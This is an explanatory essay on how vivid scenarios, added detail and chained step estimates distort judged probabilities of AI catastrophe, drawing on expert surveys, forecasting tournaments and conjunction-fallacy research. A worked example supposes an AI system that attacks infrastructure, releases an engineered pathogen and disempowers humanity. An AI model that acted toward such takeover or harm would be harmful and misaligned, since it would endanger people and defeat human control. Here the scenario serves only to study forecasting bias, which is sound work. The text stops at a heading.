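# How narrative detail and step-by-step decomposition distort probability estimates of AI catastrophe

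## Background: where AI catastrophe probabilities come from

Researchers, forecasters and company executives have estimated the probability that advanced artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity or permanently take control of the future from humans. People often call such an estimate p(doom). It is a judged probability, meaning the number a person states, which may differ from the probability that the best available evidence would support. The number depends on what the person knows about AI, and possibly also on whether they reached it through a hunch, a story about how events could unfold, or multiplying the probabilities of successive steps.

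### The spread of estimates in 2026

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe reached a wide public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed his figure alongside others: the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, Elon Musk put it at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports a much wider range, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

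Surveys and panels include more people and usually define the event more precisely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a question that 1,321 AI researchers had answered in 2023. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the views of an expert panel from May and June 2026, under two assumptions about the pace of progress. In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work by 2030. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, polled 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a new project in which AI systems do the forecasting.

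| Who answered | Event | By when | Judged probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kauk |
| Language models, 2026 | Same question | No date | Median 10% | Kauk |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | Forecasting Research Institute |
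| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | AI kills roughly a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% | Harford |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Harm on the scale of over 1 million deaths or $100 billion | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | Saeri and colleagues |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |

Much of the variation in the fourth column comes from differences in the second. The same panel gave a 62% probability to a harmful event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and 5% to the death of a tenth of humanity by that year, even assuming rapid progress. Individuals' estimates also refer to different outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% for a "catastrophic"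 outcome and Amodei's earlier 10–25% for something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase specifies how many deaths, if any, the outcome involves.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three outcomes that the word "doom" covers. Extinction means that no living humans remain. Irreversible civilizational collapse leaves survivors who can never restore a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses any meaningful influence over its long-term course, which could happen even to a large and prosperous population. The outcomes can overlap, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. A person can consistently think extinction very unlikely and disempowerment quite likely.

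Estimates also depend on the time horizon and on how catastrophe is defined. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) discusses a project that brought together 22 people with opposed views. The concerned group put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Over the next 1,000 years, and with the event widened to include a halving of the population together with a large drop in wellbeing, the concerned group's estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

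Experts can disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe without their estimates being distorted. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People who differ that much about the technology ought to give different probabilities.

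### The arithmetic of combined events

A few rules of probability govern how such numbers should fit together, and a commuter's record of 100 mornings can illustrate them. It rained on 30 of those mornings, and the train was late on 15 of the rainy ones. The train was also late on 7 of the 70 dry mornings.

The conditional probability of one event given another is the probability of the first, assuming the second has happened. The train was late on 15 of 30 rainy mornings, so the probability of a late train given rain is 50%, compared with 22% over all mornings.

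A conjunction is "A and B both happen". Rain and a late train came together on 15 mornings, or 15%. The chain rule gives the same answer by multiplication:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15

The second factor has to be the conditional probability. Multiplying 0.30 by the overall probability, 0.22, gives 6.6%, less than half the true figure, because rain and delays tend to occur together. With more steps, each factor must be conditional on all the earlier ones.

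A disjunction is the claim that at least one of A and B happens. If 30 out of 100 mornings are rainy, 22 have a late train, and 15 have both, then adding 30 and 22 counts the 15 shared mornings twice. The probability of rain or a late train is therefore (30 + 22 − 15) / 100, or 37%. A disjunction is never less probable than either of its parts, and a conjunction, the claim that both A and B happen, is never more probable than either.

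Odds are the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't. If it rains on 30 mornings out of 100, the odds of rain are 3 to 7. A probability of 0.1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 999.

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they gave a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for the other probabilities they give. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts, because a 30% chance is compatible with either rain or sunshine on a single day.

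### Three ways of producing a number

The most common method is the holistic estimate, a single probability for the whole event, given without breaking it into parts. Hinton, whose own range is among the most quoted, told CNN that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios. The question that the 1,321 researchers answered also asks for a holistic estimate, although respondents could do their own calculations first. Readers cannot tell from a number alone where it came from. The language models in Kauk's study agreed closely on about 10%, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, so their agreement may largely reflect published human estimates.

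Another way to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe is to read a detailed, step-by-step account of how AI comes to kill everyone and turn how plausible it seems into a probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers did roughly this, though he didn't recommend a number. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes finishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, within a day and finding it useful for organizing his thoughts. He had originally meant to write about a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might cause extinction and gives example scenarios for each class.

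A chain estimate multiplies the judged probabilities of successive steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one possible sequence of steps: a hazardous process begins, has serious effects in the world, spreads, escapes human intervention, becomes a civilization-scale catastrophe, defeats attempts at preservation or recovery, and ends in an existential outcome. They attach no probabilities to it. Someone who gave each of the six transitions 70% would get 0.7⁶, or about 12%, for the final outcome once the process had begun. That figure would cover only one route. The total risk is the probability that at least one route leads to catastrophe, and blocking one route leaves the others open.

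Vivid detail in a scenario, or a long list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, may raise people's probability estimates above what the evidence supports by making the outcome easier to picture. A long chain of required steps may make estimates too low, because people who doubt every step, and perhaps forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, get a tiny number when they multiply the probabilities. If both effects are real, the same person could use the same evidence to reach two very different estimates for the same event.

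### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most elaborate early attempt to produce careful estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and related fields, along with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range geopolitical and economic questions. Over four stages, they worked first alone and then in teams, exchanging written arguments and revising their forecasts. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

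The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these medians for events caused by AI:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
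| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

AI experts gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability about eight times as high as superforecasters did. For extinction from all causes by that date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports median estimates of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. These figures are dated, since the forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT was released.

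Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for confirming evidence more freely when they faced less risk of an embarrassing result. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if the danger really were decades away.

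### What can stand in for accuracy

Weather forecasters learn whether they exaggerate by comparing thousands of forecasts with the weather. Nobody can do this for human extinction, because it has not happened, can happen only once, and would leave no one to check the forecasts. Survival would provide little evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100. The experts' 3% forecast gave that outcome a probability of 97%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% gave it 99.62%. An observer who had started at even odds between the two forecasts would then favour the lower one by 50.7% to 49.3%.

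*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed a partial substitute, reciprocal scoring, which the tournament adopted. Forecasters predict the judgments of other skilled forecasters and learn within days how close they came. In the tournament, those who predicted others' judgments best tended to give lower risk estimates. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another. Skill at predicting a group's opinion is useful evidence about the future only if that opinion is itself informative about the future.

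A distortion can still show up as inconsistency among a person's own answers. The superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median forecast of 0.225% in the tournament for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. In the survey, their median was 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI able to replace human labour entirely, arrives by 2070. Someone who gave both answers about the same event could not consistently put the chance of such AI arriving by 2070 above 22.5%, because 1% of anything higher exceeds 0.225%. If that person also put the chance at 50%, at least one of the three numbers would be wrong, though the arithmetic would not show which. This check does not apply directly to group medians, since a different person may supply the middle answer to each question.

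Survey designers can also randomly assign people to different forms of a question. Without random assignment, differences in the answers are hard to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the researchers' question, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The new version added a qualification and offered ranges instead of a blank space. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, more than two years after the researchers answered. With random assignment, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the question. The tournament team's comparison of answer formats was meant to reveal such a difference. Even then, the difference shows that the form of the question matters, but not which form gives the better answer.

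We can tell which estimate is better only when the outcome is known. Psychologists can have people estimate the chances of ordinary events, with and without added detail or intermediate steps, and then count how often the events happen. Smaller AI harms are closer to the subject, and Harford sees their visibility as an advantage of forecasting them. However, those forecasts may reveal little about the chance of catastrophe. Rodriguez and Harris discuss the 22-participant project, whose organizers looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the sceptical and concerned groups closer together. The best question was expected to close about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 25.

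## How added detail makes a described event seem more likely

A story about how an event could happen makes more claims than a bare statement that it will happen, so it can be wrong in more ways. By the conjunction rule, "A and B" is never more probable than A alone. People who judge "A and B" more probable commit the conjunction fallacy.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, traced the fallacy largely to representativeness, the degree to which an outcome resembles people's mental picture of the person or situation involved. Resemblance is easier to judge than probability, and people often judge it instead. A detail that fits the picture increases the resemblance, but it can only shrink the set of cases that match the description or leave it the same size. The judged probability can therefore rise while the true probability falls.

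### Linda and the heart attack

In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They had people rank eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist. Of 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. So did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

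Another group ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and the average rankings for resemblance and probability were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the conjunction below its parts. Adding feminism raised the judged probability because it matched the fuller description.

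A detail can also make an event seem more likely by explaining it. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. In a crime story, people ranked "killed one of his employees" as less probable than the same killing with a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police. A cause or motive tended to have this effect when it explained the outcome well, seemed fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted.

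A detail that fits the evidence can make an event seem more likely than a detail that is more probable on its own. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review of three decades of research, describes an experiment about a person with a degree in violin performance. Participants chose the most probable of three statements: that the person was an expert mountaineer, a mountaineer who gave music lessons, or a mountaineer who owned an umbrella. They considered owning an umbrella more likely than giving music lessons, but 83% of those who committed the fallacy chose the statement about music lessons. The degree is evidence that the person gave music lessons but is irrelevant to whether they owned an umbrella. This result counts against several rival explanations, including the one that attributes the fallacy to random error, which a later section discusses.

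### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be completely suspended, both in 1983. Both groups answered on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

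The forecasters' estimates averaged 0.14% for the diplomatic break alone and 0.47% for the invasion together with the break. These averages are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very high answers. Added detail also raised estimates by a statistically significant but smaller factor in a second question for the forecasters and in an earlier study of 245 students.

| Who judged | Event alone | Event with added detail | Alone | With detail |
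|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet diplomatic break | Russian invasion of Poland and the break | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% drop in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the drop | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Students | Flood drowning over 1,000 people in North America | Californian earthquake causing such a flood | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil question showed a smaller effect because a large drop in consumption already brings rising prices to mind. Presumably, few people thought of Poland when they read about a diplomatic break.

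Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so nobody stated that an invasion and a break together were more likely than a break. The contradiction appears only when the two groups' answers are compared. People ranking statements about Linda had both statements on the same page and could have caught their mistake by comparing them. Someone who reads a single AI scenario and estimates its probability, like the forecasters, has no second version to compare it with.

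### What the critics found

The fallacy is much rarer in some problems when the question asks for counts instead of percentages. In another version of the heart-attack question, Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher answer to the second question. The rate fell to 25% when the questions asked how many out of 100 men fit each description, and to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

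Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that counts help because "probable" has several ordinary meanings, such as "plausible" or "credible". They had 18 students in Munich solve the Linda problem and then explain "probable" to an imaginary foreigner. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the conjunction rule gave no mathematical explanation. *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?* offers a different reason. In its experiment, counts helped only if the question named a group to count within, and questions about probability could also reduce errors.

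But students who answer both heart-attack questions can notice that one group of men contains the other. When people see only one version, asking for counts prevents the error less reliably. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tried to settle a dispute between Hertwig and Kahneman, with Mellers as the arbiter. In the first experiment, one group estimated that 24.6 of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and another that 39.9 were "bank tellers and feminists". Clearer phrases, such as "bank tellers who are feminists", also produced the effect. A second experiment gave people no other category to judge, and the effect remained with the plain "and" but disappeared with the clearer phrases. A third experiment added several other categories, and the effect returned for the one clearer phrase the researchers retested. In the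 first experiment, a parallel story about James, a bohemian who might be a Republican and an artist, produced no effect.

In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 people, each of whom saw one version. For Linda, the average estimate was 9.9 bank tellers out of 100, but 18.8 bank tellers and feminists. For James, the estimates were 18.4 Republicans and 15.2 Republicans and artists, so again the added detail did not raise the number. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had built their problems to produce errors and that their results don't show how common such errors are. The fallacy is real, but extra detail doesn't always inflate an estimate.

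The criticism about counts applies only weakly to the Istanbul result, because a diplomatic break in 1983 has no obvious group of 100 cases to count within, and the forecasters were already answering in percentages. The fallacy also doesn't depend on a loose reading of "probable". Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002), in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, found it just as often when they asked people to bet.

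Another objection is that people read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". On that reading, ranking the feminist bank teller higher is not a mistake. Researchers have blocked this reading by adding "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option. According to the review of three decades of research, the fallacy then became less common, but most participants still committed it. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson also found that people often committed the fallacy in bets worded to discourage this reading. The objection doesn't apply to the forecasters, because those who judged the diplomatic break alone had not seen the statement about Poland and so had no cue to read "a break" as "a break without an invasion".

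Some forecasters might have made a different misreading, taking "an invasion and a break" to mean "a break, if there is an invasion", which deserves a much higher probability. Tversky and Kahneman checked for this in the heart-attack problem. Students who committed the fallacy gave the conjunction an average of 45%, whereas a separate group gave 59% when asked directly about heart attacks among men over 55. This suggested that the students had not simply swapped one question for the other, though the researchers thought that the conditional probability might pull estimates of the conjunction upwards. In Istanbul, the average of 0.47% is far too low for most forecasters to have been answering the conditional question, but a minority who did could still have raised the average. If just under a quarter of the group had answered 25% and the rest 0.14%, the geometric mean would also have been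 0.47%.

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, argue more radically that the conjunction rule applies only when everyone has the same information and nobody can learn from the outcome, as with a fair die. They think that in ordinary life people judge how little an outcome would surprise them. Learning that Linda is a bank teller would make people revise their picture of her more than learning that she is a feminist bank teller.

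Among computer science students, 64% judged the conjunction more probable in the usual Linda problem, compared with 39% when "Linda" was a record that a database search had returned by chance. Another 157 students bet on a simulated die with four green faces and two red ones. They could bet either that the second roll would be red, or that the first would be green and the second red. At first 61% chose the conjunction, but after 30 rounds only 29% did.

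This objection could apply to Istanbul, since few forecasters can have known everything relevant about Soviet policy. Maguire and colleagues extend it to Tversky and Kahneman's geopolitical questions, though they tested none of them. If they are right about how people think, the 0.47% would measure how unsurprising the story was and could not be used as the probability of the event. They accept that a bet on a conjunction never pays out as often as a bet on one of its parts. Estimates of AI catastrophe are meant to inform decisions about how much to spend on prevention, and for that purpose the conjunction rule holds however much the forecaster has left to learn. The die experiment also suggests that repeated feedback weakens the error, but forecasters cannot get repeated feedback on an event that can happen only once.

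### Yudkowsky on burdensome details

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later argued in a book with Nate Soares that superhuman AI would kill everyone, applied these findings to predictions about technology. In his essay *Burdensome Details*, he considers how the forecasters could have avoided the error when each saw only one version. He says they should have become suspicious at the word "and" and lowered their estimates by a factor of at least four. He adds that they should have thought about why the two countries might break off relations, because the statement without the added detail covers a break for any reason.

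Yudkowsky's essay advises readers to separate a story into its claims and ask how anybody could know each one. He imagines a futurist who predicts that China will reject an arms-control agreement on nanotechnology and so begin an arms race that ends in war. Evidence that such a war could happen is not evidence that China would start it. He suggests adding up the improbability of the details instead of averaging it. If two independent claims have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/16, the probability that both are true is 1/32. Someone who averages their plausibility lets the more likely claim make up for the less likely one.

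The factor of four is less well supported than the general advice. The two averages from Istanbul differ by a factor of 3.4, so dividing 0.47% by four gives about 0.12%, slightly below the estimate for the break alone. If an invasion of Poland was only one of several likely causes, the correction should have been larger. Dividing by four also assumes that the lower estimate was sound, but Yudkowsky's other suggestion, to think of possible reasons for a break, would probably have raised it.

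One reader objected in a comment on the essay that writers of detailed futures usually mean "something like this will happen", and give details because abstract warnings are hard to follow. That is a fair defence of the writers, but it leaves readers with the harder job of deciding how much they can infer from a convincing example about all the other ways the event could happen.

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies the same argument to human extinction. It describes an experiment by other researchers in which business students about to travel to Bangkok said what they would pay for terrorism insurance. They offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for the flights in both directions and $7.44 for the whole trip. Yudkowsky fears that societies will make the same mistake with global risks, and pay more to stop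 one vivid threat than for a defence against many.

He points out that detail can also make a technology seem safer than it is. Someone might argue that a technology is harmless because a UN commission will develop it first, keep it from spreading until a defence exists, and then maintain that defence forever. Each step sounds reassuring, but the argument works only if all three happen. A detailed account of how AI companies will keep their systems under control deserves as much suspicion as a detailed account of how they will fail.

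Yudkowsky described extinction as a disjunctive event, because any of several dangers could cause it, including some that nobody has foreseen. Tversky and Kahneman had found that people tend to underestimate the probability of such events. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% probability, for example, the chance that at least one occurs is 52%. Yudkowsky therefore did not conclude that people overestimate the risk of extinction.

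### A pair of statements about AI

The same design works for AI. One group would judge the first of these statements, and another group the second:

- AI disempowers humanity by 2040.
- By 2040, an AI system built by OpenAI carries out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, releases an engineered pathogen and disempowers humanity.

Suppose a careful forecaster gives the first statement 5%. If AI does disempower humanity by 2040, they see a 30% chance that OpenAI built the system responsible. Given that, they see a 40% chance of such a cyberattack, and given the cyberattack, a 25% chance of the pathogen. Multiplying these gives 3%, so the second statement should get 3% of 5%, or 0.15%. The numbers are invented, but any forecaster who thinks other labs and methods are possible must give the second statement a lower probability than the first.

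The Istanbul result suggests that a group seeing only the second statement might still give it a higher probability than another group gives the first. The cyberattack and the pathogen explain how a computer program could overpower people who control armies and power stations, just as the invasion of Poland explained how a diplomatic break could come about. The lab's name explains much less, and may add as little as the violinist's umbrella did. People who follow AI closely have already heard of both methods and may think of them while judging the first statement. That would narrow the gap, as Tversky and Kahneman suspected with oil prices, so the effect could be strongest among newcomers. A later section examines a survey of AI researchers that found a similar pattern with different wording.

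Suppose the first group gives an average of 3% and the second gives 6%. The two averages can't both be right, but the conjunction rule doesn't show which one is wrong. Perhaps 3% is right for disempowerment by any route, and the detailed story should get only 0.1%. Or perhaps 3% is too low, because the people who judged the bare statement failed to think of routes that would have worried them. Tversky and Kahneman allowed that people may overestimate events that make a good story, underestimate events that don't, or do both.

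The fallacy is therefore a reason to think that people overrate a specific AI story relative to the general class of AI catastrophes, but not that they overrate the class itself. A critic who shows that the pathogen is implausible makes that story less likely, but lowers the probability of AI catastrophe in general only by the amount that route contributed.

The story could still inflate the general estimate in another way. A reader who wrongly gives the detailed version 6%, and knows the conjunction rule, will conclude that disempowerment by any route is at least 6% likely. The Istanbul experiment can't show whether this happens, because the forecasters who read about Poland never estimated the overall chance of a diplomatic break.

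## How imagining or reading a story raises the judged chance of its outcome

Other psychologists have had people imagine or explain an outcome and then estimate how probable it is in general, a kind of estimate the Istanbul forecasters never gave. People who first imagine or explain the outcome usually give a higher number than people who don't.

Raising an estimate after imagining or reading a story doesn't violate any rule of probability. Someone who puts the chance of a war at 5% before reading a war story and at 15% afterwards may have learned something from it. But in most of these experiments, the participants had little new information, because they made up the explanations themselves from facts that the comparison group also had.

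### Imagined elections, arrests and diseases

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason match, but had no such effect on their predictions of the team's record.

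Some of the students also had to explain the outcome they imagined, and their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it. The result is therefore more relevant to readers of AI scenarios, who picture events but seldom write explanations of them.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined being arrested for a crime, or winning a contest, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In another experiment, some homeowners heard about the benefits of cable television and others imagined enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about them. But subscribing is a choice, so imagining the benefits may have made homeowners want cable more without changing any probability estimate.

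Imagining an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. The illness had either familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, or hard-to-imagine ones, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. The effect reversed for the hard-to-imagine symptoms, with students who tried to imagine the illness rating it as less likely than those who had only read about it.

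Some AI catastrophes are also much harder to picture than others. A gradual and permanent loss of human influence has no victims or date, unlike an engineered plague, and the world may still be prosperous. A person who tries and fails to imagine such a loss may conclude that it is improbable, but that failure isn't evidence about AI, just as the unfamiliarity of a disease's symptoms isn't evidence about the chance of infection.

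Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. The finding has held up across many topics. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe the first demonstration, in which people read case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical but still thought it more likely afterwards. In another experiment the paper describes, people who had explained a theory remained more confident in it a week later.

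Repetition can strengthen the effect. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine 90 encounters, each involving a person, a place and an object they knew. The next day, the students imagined half of the encounters once more and half four more times, then rated how plausible each was on a five-point scale. Unpleasant encounters averaged 2.27 after one repetition and 2.77 after four. Pleasant ones averaged 2.47 and 2.81. The difference for neutral ones, 2.66 versus 2.79, was too small to distinguish from chance.

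Emotional events therefore seemed less plausible than neutral ones at first, but equally plausible after repetition. We can't tell from the ratings whether the students' initial doubt was justified or excessive. The students rated plausibility rather than likelihood because the researchers feared that likelihood estimates would all be near zero. People who follow the AI debate encounter the same few takeover stories repeatedly, and those stories are seldom emotionally neutral.

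More recent research mostly concerns people's own lives. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people tend to believe more strongly in an imagined future event when the imagery is better and comes more easily, and when the event fits what they know about themselves. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, a registered report (the journal reviewed the methods before the researchers collected the data), replicated a related effect in memory, in which imagining past events made people more confident that they had happened. Neither study tested forecasts of public events, as Carroll's experiments had, though those involved fewer than 200 students.

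### Why imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

The oldest explanation is availability, the habit of judging how probable something is by how easily it comes to mind. Carroll favoured it, and the disease experiment supports it, since the instruction to imagine had opposite effects depending on how hard the task was. Detail and emotion may also contribute. In Szpunar and Schacter's experiment, the students whose plausibility ratings rose most also reported larger increases in ease (a correlation of 0.42), detail (0.38) and emotional arousal (0.59). With only 30 students, those correlations can't establish which of the three mattered.

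Koehler argues that explaining how something could happen makes it seem more likely because people temporarily assume that it does happen, then check how well the assumption accounts for what they know. This changes which facts they look for and how they interpret them. Suppose an AI company spends heavily on security. Someone explaining an AI takeover may take the spending as a sign that the company fears its own systems, while someone explaining how humans stayed in control may take it as one reason they did. The spending fits both stories, but someone working on only one has no reason to check whether it also fits the other.

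People may also stop looking for other explanations once they have one good one. Hirt and Markman tested this with 307 students, who read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. The two had given equally risky answers to a questionnaire, so the information showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others explained why they might make worse ones. When the students later justified their own opinions, those who had written one explanation mentioned an average of 1.29 possible relationships, compared with 1.55 among students who had explained nothing.

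These explanations are compatible, and all of them could affect someone reading an AI scenario, but they suggest different remedies. A duller story would be enough if ease of imagining were the only cause, but people who neglect rival outcomes need to think about another outcome.

### Explaining a rival outcome

In the firefighter experiment, students rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive). The average was 8.2 among those who had explained nothing, 10.1 among those who had explained a positive relationship and 5.9 among those who had explained a negative one. Other students explained two different relationships, one after the other. Their averages ranged from 8.2 to 8.9, and none differed reliably from the average of those who had explained nothing. They were just as confident, so they had not moved toward the middle of the scale out of confusion.

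The Hirt and Markman experiment most useful for forecasting involved 115 baseball fans in May and June 1993. Everyone read about the seven teams in one National League division. Most then imagined that the season was over and the Montreal Expos had won the division, and wrote down what might explain it. Some of them then did the same for a second team. Finally, everyone estimated the probability that the Expos would win.

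| What the fans explained | Average judged probability of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Expos win | 69% |
| Expos win, then Cardinals win | 45% |
| Expos win, then Cubs win | 51% |
| Expos win, then a win by another team of their choice | 45% |
| Expos win, then Marlins win | 64% |

Fans who explained in writing why the Expos might win rated the team's chances 23 percentage points higher. Also explaining a win by a plausible rival removed nearly all of that increase, but explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to win, barely reduced it. Across the groups that wrote two explanations, the less plausible fans found a win by the second team, the higher they rated the Expos' chances.

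The remedy apparently worked because considering one serious rival to the Expos reminded fans of another. The Philadelphia Phillies were leading the division at the time and eventually won it. Fans who had explained only an Expos win predicted that the Phillies would finish third, on average. Those who had also explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs put the Phillies second, although they had not been thinking about how the Phillies might win.

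Explaining how a rival team could win returned people's estimates to roughly what they would have been without any story. Those estimates may still have been inaccurate. The fans who explained nothing gave one team out of seven a 46% chance, and the experiment can't show whether this was reasonable.

Among fans who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball gave lower estimates, which suggests that knowledge offered some protection. Asking people to be fair seems to help less. Hirt and Markman cite an experiment in which warning people about bias and telling them to be unbiased made no difference, but having them consider the alternative did.

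Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, identify two limits. First, in an earlier version of the firefighter experiment, a second explanation reduced the bias, but people still leaned towards the one they had written first. Second, most experiments give people a fixed list of outcomes, such as the teams in a baseball division. Litchfield and Fan described a fast-food chain whose employees kept stealing, and gave no list of possible responses. Writing several explanations made people more willing to investigate before acting, but it could also make them feel that they already had enough good explanations and needed no more information. Forecasting the effects of advanced AI resembles the fast-food problem more than the baseball one, because nobody has a complete list of the ways it could turn out.

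### Stories that other people write

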